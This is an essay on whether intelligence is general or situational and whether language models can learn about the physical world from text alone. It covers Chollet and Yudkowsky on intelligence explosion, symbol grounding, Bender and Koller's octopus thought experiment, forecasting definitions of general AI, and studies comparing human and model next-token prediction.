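In 2017, two years before he defined intelligence as efficient learning, François Chollet used the situational view to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly smarter than humans designs a smarter AI, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind. Chollet wrote that intelligence is situational and that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain could survive for more than a few days in an octopus's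 body at the bottom of the sea. He also pointed to feral children, who grow up without human culture and, on his account, never develop human intelligence. He argued that because a mind depends so heavily on its body, upbringing and surroundings, improving the brain alone can't raise intelligence without limit, just as a faster conveyor belt alone can't speed up a factory.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no mind does well in every conceivable environment, but denied that all minds are therefore equally specialised. Humans, unlike octopuses, can get to the Moon. They can function there, although evolution never prepared them for it, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth. In particular, past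 observations are still a guide to future ones there.

His main argument compares ways of predicting coin flips. One program always gives heads a probability of 0.73. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, no program can do better. A second program uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads the probability (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 5/6 after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred flips of this coin, it is close to 0.73, and the same program can learn that another coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person can also notice that a sequence such as HTTHTTHTT repeats, while Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the flips are heads.

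The table gives the long-run average of −log₂ P, the penalty used in training language models, so lower is better. A program that always predicted 50-50 would score 1 everywhere.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTT repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.73 | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Person who spots patterns | 0.84 | 0.37 | close to 0 |

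In every column, each predictor does at least as well as the one above it, so no choice of weights for these three environments could reverse the order. Other environments could reverse it. For example, if patterns always broke off as soon as they became obvious, spotting them would be a disadvantage. Yudkowsky answers that the real world has plenty of regularity, so we needn't care much how anyone would do in a world without it.

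Yudkowsky says the answer for the octopus depends on facts nobody has established. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the program that always answers 0.73. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73 but can change. After a thousand flips of the 7% coin, the rule's answer would fall to about 0.13. He also expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, since they learn to fly planes.

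His reply about feral children is similar. Human children have nearly always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for them to be able to do without human company, but it doesn't follow that no mind could do without it.

Finally, he objects to the inference that a system that needs some experience must need a lot of it. In three days, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play the board game Go far better than any human, using only games against itself.

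Yudkowsky's argument about generality is the stronger one. But Go is a very favourable example for learning speed, because a computer can reproduce the whole environment exactly and play as many games as needed. A system can't practise carrying toasters that way without a toaster or a very good simulation. Yudkowsky's two models of the octopus problem also fit the text-only case rather well. A system that has only read about the world may start out wrong about some physical matter. We then need to know whether it would stay wrong, like the model stuck at 0.73, or correct itself once it could test its beliefs, like a model that learns from flipping the coin.

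### The brilliant thermostat

The program that always outputs 0.73 is perfect in its niche, so it counts as highly intelligent on a strict environment-relative measure, as do the thermostat and the pocket calculator. Wakeling and Bak more or less accept this kind of result. The bacterium *E. coli* moves towards glucose when it senses some, and otherwise flips over and moves in a random direction. Wakeling and Bak call this an intelligent way of finding food and see no difference in principle between the bacterium and us. Most people would rather conclude that the measure is wrong. Barack and Jaegle's minimum excludes the rock but not the thermostat, because a thermostat does control the temperature.

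The obvious reply is to require competence across a broad range of tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the word "intelligence" and evaluating generality, which it first defines as average performance over a distribution of tasks. A thermostat scores poorly if the distribution includes many tasks besides heating. But someone still has to choose the distribution, as with Goertzel's definition.

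Dhar and colleagues also point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty, calculate how widely the successes are spread across difficulty levels, and use 1 divided by this spread as a direct measure of generality.

Used alone, that second measure lets the thermostat back in. Their formula for the spread S is

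S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. Suppose a device succeeds at 1% of tasks at every difficulty up to 1 and at nothing harder. Its S is about 0.03, so its generality is about 35. A system that succeeds at every task up to a difficulty of 4 has an S of about 2.3 and a generality of only 0.43. The breadth reply therefore has to keep the average.

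Another reply is to test adaptation by putting the system somewhere new and seeing whether it recovers. The thermostat, the calculator and the 0.73 program all fail because nothing in them changes with experience. Wakeling and Bak's networks do better than the bacterium because they can unlearn habits that stop working. Chollet's ARC puzzles are a test of this kind. On his weblog, Simon Willison quotes Chollet as saying that failure on the first version shows a near-total inability to cope with unfamiliar situations. The tester doesn't need to list every environment, but does have to decide what counts as new.

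Another reply is to consider how much a system needs in order to learn. Chollet has more recently called intelligence "a conversion ratio", in a post that Towell quotes and mostly disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. This reply is weak against the thermostat unless it includes a rule about built-in skill, because a device that never learns uses no resources for learning. Chollet's rule is to count priors as well as experience. But it is hard to say where the counting should start. A language model may pick up a new format from five examples after reading more than any person could, and a child learns quickly with a brain that evolution took a very long time to shape.

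Adaptation is the strongest reply, since it excludes the thermostat without needing weights for every environment. Breadth works if the evaluator states the scope, and the amount of resources a system needs to learn is useful for comparing systems that can learn. But each reply depends on what a system does outside its home environment or how it acquired its abilities, so a defender who adopts any of them has given up the strict environment-relative measure.

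### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A tired speaker may lose track of a long sentence and still know its grammar. The same distinction applies to other abilities.

Two cases from the philosophy of dispositions, both of which Barack and Jaegle mention, show that performance doesn't always reflect competence. A fragile glass packed in soft material doesn't break when struck, but it is still fragile. A styrofoam cup isn't fragile, but it will end up in pieces if someone who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever it is struck. A test that only records breakages would classify the glass as not fragile and the cup as fragile.

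The packed glass shows why a single failure proves little, but it also suggests how to avoid excusing every failure. Anyone who claims that something is hiding a competence should be able to identify the obstacle, and the performance should appear once it is removed. The primatologist Frans de Waal describes gibbons that did badly on a test in which they had to pull strings lying on a flat surface. Their hook-like hands suit branches, so they found the strings hard to pick up. When an experimenter raised the strings to shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problem. The claim that a silly prompt made GPT-3 give silly answers can be tested in the same way, by changing the prompt.

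Leahy's excuse is different. If GPT-3 never had the data to learn how objects behave, then it lacks the competence, and no obstacle is keeping it from using one it already has. Training it further would give it a new ability, just as teaching the woman from the desert to swim would give her one.

The opposite error is to expect intelligent systems to succeed in the same ways humans do, as the first experimenters did with the gibbons. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even very capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious, and that such errors alone don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere, because people who do well on the test tend to have other abilities that a machine may lack.

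Random Developer's pizza restaurant test doesn't require the AI to succeed in the way a human would, because it only measures whether the restaurant works. Someone who insisted that the AI knead the dough would be testing a different ability, which may be reasonable if they care about that ability.

### What forecasters mean by general AI

Anyone forecasting the arrival of general AI has to decide which abilities to require. The forecasting site Metaculus has two much-used questions on this. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), was earlier titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, although its criteria didn't include any robotics.

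The harder question omits the word "weakly". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on Manifold, another forecasting site, includes its conversation test. The aggregator Longterm Wiki reproduces a requirement that the system be able to assemble a model car from instructions when equipped with suitable actuators. It also lists two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and APPS (programming problems).

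| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to catch the machine out |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to; 75th percentile on SAT maths | High scores on MMLU |
| Programming | None | High scores on APPS |
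| Learning a new task | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | None |
| Bodily action | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or an equivalent |
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both questions require a single system, and the wording quoted in Matuschak's notes rules out one "cobbled together" from specialised parts. A text-only system can't satisfy even the easier question, which requires reading the SAT from images of the pages and playing the video game from the screen. The easier question also limits practice to fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data and fewer than 100 hours of the game. Somewhat like Chollet's definition, it therefore takes into account how much practice a system needs to learn,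 which the harder question doesn't.

As well as a robotics test, the harder question has a tougher conversation test, a programming test and a higher human standard, so the four years between the medians are not simply the time robots need to catch up. The medians also move for reasons that have little to do with robots. In a 2025 copy, they were November 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for general AI. By July 2026, the first had moved about nine months later and the second about eight months earlier, shrinking the gap from about five and a half years to just over four.

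A system could be impressive in most respects and still fail to resolve the easier question because of one odd item, such as an old video game. The forecasters are also very uncertain. In June 2026, their median for weakly general AI was still June 2028, and Metaculus displayed a range from November 2026 to March 2032. To isolate the effect of robotics, Metaculus would need a third question identical to the harder one but without the Ferrari task.

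Other definitions leave out the body. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Barack and Jaegle quote him, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly all areas. The areas he named include scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, but not bodily skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute also used a non-physical definition in a survey it ran in April and May 2026, reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. An AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. Those dates are at least fourteen years later than Metaculus's median for a system that can also assemble the model Ferrari. Different people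 answered, and the standard was also far higher, since beating top professionals at every desk job is much harder than passing a few exams and assembling a model car.

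## Arguments over whether the world can be learned from text

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, left the body out of his test for thinking machines long before Bostrom left it out of his account of superintelligence. Before proposing the test, Turing considered a machine with a body. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and motors. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, which would endanger the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this was probably a sure way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

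Turing then asked what a brain with almost no body could usefully do, and suggested five fields: games, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought games and cryptography were especially suitable because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning languages would be the most impressive because it is the most human of the five, but he doubted that it was feasible, since it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. He was too pessimistic, at least about fluent writing.

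Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, chose conversation as his test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Typing usefully separates physical from intellectual capacities. Turing didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty contests, any more than a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

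Turing's test is typed, but a machine could be trained for it in other ways. He thought one good approach might be to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He also thought a machine could learn without legs or perhaps even eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and became a successful writer. He wrote that her case showed education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But it is poor evidence for learning from text alone, because Keller learned her first words by touching things while her teacher spelled their names into her hand.

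Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Peeking Behind the Screen* that the Turing test indirectly tests for a human body, even though it is conducted by typing. If the judges were rigorous enough, he argues, only something that had lived a human life in an essentially human body could pass. He concludes that the test is too hard to be a useful measure of intelligence, just as lifting a 25-tonne rock would be a useless test of strength.

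### Words that lead only to other words

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known reason for doubting that a machine could get its understanding from words alone. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up an unknown word leads endlessly to other unknown words. This would be very hard for someone who already spoke another language, although people decipher ancient scripts in a similar way, by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output.

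In Harnad's solution, a system first learns some basic categories, such as horses and stripes, by finding the features in its sensory input that distinguish members of each category from everything else. It can then learn other categories from descriptions, so it doesn't have to ground every word separately. If it learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. So Harnad accepts that text can teach a great deal to a system that already has some experience, but he objects to starting without any.

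Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed a tougher test, the Total Turing Test, in which the candidate must do everything that people can do with real objects as well as with words. One of his reasons was the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which the philosopher John Searle imagines answering Chinese messages by following a book of rules for manipulating the characters. His replies look perfect to people outside, but he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand it either. It is harder for Searle to take the place of a robot than of a program that manipulates symbols, because the robot's sensors are part of the system.

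Harnad also suspected that a machine would need robotic abilities even to pass the typed test. He found it hard to imagine anything chatting coherently about objects forever from "hearsay" alone. He pointed out that many species can handle objects without having language, but he knew of none with language that couldn't handle objects.

This shows how evolution produced language, but not whether there is another way to produce it, and GPT-3 is roughly the sort of case Harnad said he didn't know of. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) suggests that biases inherent in language at a very large scale help to explain how ChatGPT does so well. He still denies that it understands anything, because it has no direct sensorimotor grounding. This doesn't necessarily mean he has moved from predicting bad conversation to disputing what good conversation proves, because his typed test has no time limit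 and some impressive conversations don't refute the prediction.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a similar argument about language models in particular. They distinguish form, the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which connects form to something outside language. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", for example, i concerns an actual window.

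In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who knows no English and can't see the islands, taps the cable. O is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies accurately, and it learns which words occur in similar contexts and can replace one another. But if someone showed O a coconut and a mango, it couldn't tell which word referred to which fruit.

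O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O manages small talk about daily life, because the replies only need to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. O can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but it may remember how B replied to similar messages about nails and mangoes, and send "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and the deception would end there if A survived long enough to notice. When Bender and Koller gave A's request to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

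The bear example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because O has only seen messages between two people, whereas a language model's training text includes many pages about bears, sticks and knots, which it can recombine into sensible advice. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people always have new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But this assumes that O can only succeed by grasping meanings or by memorising. A program that adds numbers can handle infinitely many sums without storing any of them, and O might likewise learn general rules about how the things mentioned in the messages behave.

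Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on the premise that form alone doesn't contain enough evidence to work out how form relates to the world. To support this premise, they imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without seeing any inputs or outputs. They then ask the model to run a program. They call this test "patently unfair" and say that is their point, because the unfairness shows what the training data lacks. Leahy cited the same kind of unfairness to excuse a model's failures.

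Some of Bender and Koller's colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output the code should give for a given input. Bender and Koller grant this, but say that a human developer would have to equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. This seems unnecessary, because a model that works out what the code does will predict the stated output better, and training favours this even if nobody tells the model what a unit test is. Ordinary writing contains something similar whenever a person describes doing something and then reports what happened.

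Some programs learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. Bender and Koller admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That would save their conclusion but make it less informative about what a text-only system can do.

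Picking out objects may be too strict a requirement. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. *Understanding AI* (2024) distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding, treats grounding as a matter of degree, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. O's word "coconut" is causally linked to coconuts through the cable and A and B, but that link wouldn't help O choose the right fruit. The dispute is partly about words, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) drops the term "understanding".

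Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn solely by predicting text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning if its data also included photos or records of whether a conversation had succeeded. The argument therefore does not cover today's models that learn from images as well as text.

### Language as a thin record

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in *AI and the limits of language* (Noema, August 2022) that the limits of language models come from language rather than from the models. They rejected the old philosophical view that knowing something just means thinking the right sentence and seeing how it connects to others. Much of what people know isn't in sentences. Some furniture companies, for instance, print assembly instructions using only diagrams.

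Browning and LeCun argue that language is a compressed way of passing on information, which works because listeners fill in what the speaker leaves out. Someone who hears that the soup boiled over already knows about hot liquids, stoves and the mess they can make. A system trained on language alone lacks this background, so they conclude that its understanding will stay shallow however long it is trained, although they allow that a shallow understanding is enough for many purposes.

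The argument that text leaves out knowledge of the world is convincing for bodily skills. Nobody has written a description of riding a bicycle that lets a reader get on and ride away. The argument is less convincing for physical knowledge, because one writer often explains what another leaves out. For example, a page about cleaning stoves will describe what boiled-over soup does to them. However, text misrepresents how common things are. People write more about soup that boils over than about soup that stays in the pan, and they rarely call a dog four-legged, an example Bender and Koller mention.

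### Predicting what produced the text

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be much harder than writing it, so a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A person can write a line by choosing 89 and 97, multiplying them, and putting the product, 8,633, first. But a model that predicts the line from left to right has to find the factors of 8,633, which is harder, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for very large numbers.

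Yudkowsky makes the same point about the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to record what happened, while a predictor needs to work out what would happen. A perfect predictor of all the text on the internet would therefore need to know a great deal about the world.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar case in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in March 2023. He called text a projection of the world and said a network that predicts text very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. His example was a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. A reader must have followed the clues to predict the name.

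Both sides use this sort of metaphor. Bender and Koller also call language a projection, in their case of speakers' intentions, but they think it hopeless to reconstruct those intentions from form alone. In his blog post *GPT as Syntactic Shadow-Puppetry*, Harnad says GPT has the shape of the shadows of knowledge.

One shadow doesn't reveal an object's shape, because a cylinder can cast a circle or a rectangle depending on where the light is. Several shadows from different angles can reveal it, and medical scanners use this principle to build a three-dimensional picture from X-rays. Text likewise describes toasters from many angles, in recipes, repair guides and fire reports, but it probably describes how firmly to hold a ripe tomato from far fewer.

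Connor Blake, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how we know that a model can extract enough about the world from its shadow in text. The prediction argument doesn't answer this, because even a perfect predictor needs information only about the facts that affect the text. If two possible worlds would have produced exactly the same text, a model can't learn which one is real by predicting that text.

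Real models are also far from perfect predictors, and training may do little to teach them a rare physical fact. Suppose that in a text of a million tokens, only ten depend on whether toasters outweigh pencils. If learning this raised the probability of each of those ten from 1/2 to 1, the average of −log P would fall by

10 × log 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.000007

using natural logarithms. A slight improvement in style that raised the probability of every token by 1% of its value would lower the average by about 0.01, which is more than a thousand times as much. A model can therefore become much better at prediction while remaining wrong about toasters.

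### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but cannot sense anything. In the eleventh century, Avicenna had imagined a man who comes into existence floating in the air, unable to see, hear or feel even his own limbs, and argued that this man would still know that he existed. A pure thinker might also be able to do logic and arithmetic.

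Chalmers argues that pure thinkers, which can think but have no senses, are possible in principle. If he is right, a language model's lack of senses isn't enough to show that it doesn't think. He doesn't claim that language models do think, since they might fail to for some other reason. He also accepts significant limits on what a pure thinker could think about. For example, it presumably couldn't know what red looks like.

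Harnad remarked in 1991 that a body was unlikely to have a mind if it lost every sense, but nobody can point to a clear case on either side. Chalmers's argument is a good reply to people who say that a text-only system can't think at all, but it does little to settle the dispute about physical knowledge, because a pure thinker brilliant at arithmetic might still not know how to load a van.

### Proofs about text and meaning

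*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) is an attempt to make part of the dispute precise. It describes a learner that never sees what expressions stand for but can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. These answers represent the clues that text provides when, for example, a program states that 2 + 3 equals 5. The learner succeeds if it can represent expressions in a way that preserves which ones are equivalent.

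If every expression has a fixed value whatever the context, the learner can succeed by searching all possible expressions in a fixed order and representing each expression it is given by the first one with the same value. "2 + 3" and "4 + 1" then get the same representation. The search always ends, because every expression at least equals itself.

The result changes if an expression's value can depend on its context, as the value of x does in a program. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved that for some classes of such languages, no program can do the task, because two expressions are equivalent only if they agree in every context, and there may be infinitely many contexts. Two formulas containing x might agree for every value up to a million and differ at the next one, and a learner can't rule this out with a finite number of checks.

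These assumptions make learning easier than in real life in some ways and harder in others. Real text doesn't answer every question truthfully, but people can count as understanding two expressions without knowing that the two agree in infinitely many contexts. The positive result also wouldn't satisfy Bender and Koller, because a learner could know that "2 + 3" and "5" are equivalent without being able to pick out five coconuts.

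Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a more encouraging result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog". They assumed that writers try to be informative and avoid redundancy, and that the model has learned exactly how likely these writers are to produce each text. After writing that Rex is a poodle, such a writer gains nothing by adding that he is a dog, just as nobody gains anything by writing "Rex is a dog" twice. A sentence x therefore entails a sentence y exactly when

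p(xy) / p(x) = p(yy) / p(y)

Here p(xy) is the probability of writing x followed by y, and p(x) is the probability of writing x and then stopping. Someone who knew all these probabilities could work out which sentences entail which others without ever observing the things they describe.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar test to real language models. It detected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicted. They suggested that the theory hadn't allowed for how often people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. So the probabilities do contain information about entailment, but the proof was wrong about how people's writing puts it there.

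### A child's eyes and a model's text

In early 2024, LeCun compared the amount of data that reaches a child's eyes in four years with the amount of text a language model is trained on. He published a different version of the calculation later that year.

| | Early 2024 | Later in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Child's waking time | 16,000 hours (5.76 × 10⁷ seconds) | 16,000 hours |
| Fibres in both optic nerves | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁶ |
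| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| **Data reaching the child** | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Tokens of training text | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Data in the text** | 2 × 10¹³ bytes | 6 × 10¹³ bytes |
| Child's data divided by the text | about 58 | about 1.9 |

LeCun rounded the first ratio to 50. He added that a person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to finish the text. He concluded that text is too scarce and carries too little information to teach a system how the world works.

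Most of the difference between the two versions comes from the rate per fibre. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, used recordings from guinea pigs to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. For two eyes that is 2.5 million bytes per second, close to LeCun's later figure of 2 million and far below his earlier 20 million. With the lower rate, the child's advantage is only about twofold, and the estimates aren't accurate enough for that to mean much.

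A count of bytes also ignores redundancy. At the lower rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing. If, for illustration, 1% of the visual data is new, the child's total falls to 1.15 × 10¹² bytes. Text is also redundant. If English contains about 1 bit of information per character, a four-character token contains about half a byte, and the 2 × 10¹³ tokens contain about 10¹³ bytes. On these assumptions, the total for text is almost nine times the child's total.

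LeCun answers that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction, because a model can predict the next frame of a video only if that frame has something in common with the earlier ones. That is true, but it makes the number of bytes a bad measure of how much a system can learn, since a system can learn nothing from random noise, however many bytes it contains.

Other ways of counting give very different totals. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and behaviour proceed at about 10 bits per second. Over the child's 16,000 hours, that comes to 72 million bytes. Turing guessed in 1950 that a computer would need no more than 10⁹ bits of storage, or 125 million bytes, to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man. He thought most of the brain's storage was used for visual impressions and only a small fraction for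 the higher types of thinking.

Children born blind receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around, and studies show that they can learn a good deal about things they have never seen. So intelligence can't require a large amount of visual data. But blind children can touch, hear and move, and they live among people who respond to them, so their success doesn't show that text would be enough. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what that push did, whereas a model in training can't affect anything its text describes. This difference supports LeCun's conclusion better than his calculation does.

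### In principle and in practice

Researchers disagree about whether a system trained only on text could ever understand language. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some text-only model could do so in a nontrivial sense, given enough data and computing power (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023, *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*).

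Harnad's dictionary, the octopus, Chalmers's pure thinkers and the first two results by Merrill and his co-authors all concern this kind of possibility, so they don't depend on the size of the internet. The argument from prediction does too, as long as it is about a perfect predictor. Applying it to a real model requires the further assumption that training gets the model close enough to perfect prediction in the areas that matter.

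Browning and LeCun say "never", but their reasons mostly concern what people have written down so far. If people described everyday objects in far more detail, the written record would be fuller. LeCun's calculation also depends on how much text exists and how much a child sees. The 2024 entailment test covered only existing models. *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) raises another practical worry, that limited resources may prevent larger models from approaching understanding.

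None of the in-principle arguments rules out learning physical knowledge from text. Correct answers about objects are themselves text, and a sufficiently complete text could include them or the facts from which they follow. Harnad, Bender and Koller have a better case about recognising a coconut, which also requires connecting the word to what a coconut looks or feels like. How much physical knowledge a model learns in practice depends on how much people have written down and how much of that it recovers in training.

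## How well text-trained models do at text

A model can only recover facts from its training text by getting better at predicting that text, and people do surprisingly poorly at this task compared with models. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using a guessing game on a website. The player sees the start of a random web page and guesses the next token. The site then shows the right answer, and the player guesses the token after that.

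Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a free model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. The players were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, or members of an online group, and were paid $30 an hour. Practice didn't help much. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, ended up between 26% and 32%.

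People wrote far better than GPT-Neo-125M, but a writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh everything an unknown author might write next, much as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of the prime numbers.

The players were at a disadvantage because they didn't know how the text had been split into tokens, so they could expect the right word and still lose the point by getting its first fragment wrong. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. It isn't clear how much of this was due to tokenisation, because excluding word fragments also excludes many rare names, which models know better than people do. The sample was also small, and unlike the professionals who lost to AlphaGo, nobody in it had years of training. One of the researchers later wrote that the first version of the results,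 from 2022, had been slightly overstated, but he remained confident that people do much worse than even the smallest models in practical use.

### Perplexity

A count of right guesses ignores how confident the predictor was. The usual measure that accounts for confidence is perplexity, which is 2^L. Here L is the average of −log₂ P, the penalty that training reduces, and P is the probability the predictor gave to the text that actually came next.

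Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The values of −log₂ P are 1, 2, 3 and 1, so L is 1.75 and the perplexity is about 3.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens. If the last probability had been 1/1,024, its −log₂ P would have been 10 and the perplexity 16, so a single overconfident mistake can raise perplexity a lot. On a large mixed collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, and GPT-J-6B, a bigger free model, about 12.

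A model outputs a probability for each of roughly 50,000 tokens, which no person could do, so Shlegeris and colleagues estimated human perplexity indirectly with a second game. Its 54 players saw a short text and two possible next tokens, the real one and one that the small version of GPT-2 had generated. They rated how likely the left-hand token was to be the real one by choosing one of eleven percentages from 1% to 99%.

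A player who answers 80% is treating one token as four times as likely as the other. Since all the probabilities must add up to 1, enough of these ratios give the probability itself. If y is the real next token, and r(x, y) is the probability of x divided by the probability of y, then

P(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), over all tokens x

If the only options were "mat", "rug" and "bed", and players judged "rug" half as likely as "mat" and "bed" a quarter as likely, their likelihoods relative to "mat" would add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the probability of "mat" would be 1/1.75, or about 0.57.

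Asking about all 50,000 tokens would have taken too long, so the researchers asked players only about tokens that GPT-2 generated. To correct for GPT-2 generating some tokens much more often than others, they divided each ratio by the probability that GPT-2 would generate that token. They also pooled the answers as if all players assigned the same probabilities, although the players' probabilities surely differed.

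By this estimate, people were worse than GPT-2 small at predicting the next token. The estimate comes from 1,640 comparisons covering only 120 next tokens, and it depends heavily on how well people can turn their hunches into numbers. Some players found the scoring hard to understand. But the method also tends to make any predictor, including people, look better than it is. In a check on models, the error in L was at most half a bit, a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity, and the differences between people and models were much larger than that. So people probably do have a high perplexity, but the exact number isn't very reliable.

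An earlier, often repeated comparison favored people over GPT-3. In a 2020 presentation about GPT-3, Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. But the human figure came from a study that asked people how human various sentences seemed, fitted a curve to the ratings of sentences from some weak models, and extended the curve far beyond the data.

### Whether the contest was fair

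The guessing-game results first appeared as a forum post, and two readers argued in the comments about whether the people and the models had done the same task. One pointed out that the models took in tokens directly, while the people had to read a screen, form a conscious guess and enter it. Models held to the same terms would have scored zero, because they couldn't use the website. This reader thought a proper test of the brain's own predictions would need high-speed recordings of the whole brain. Without those recordings, the reader thought the best evidence was how well people read, write and do maths, and at the time people did all of these much better than models.

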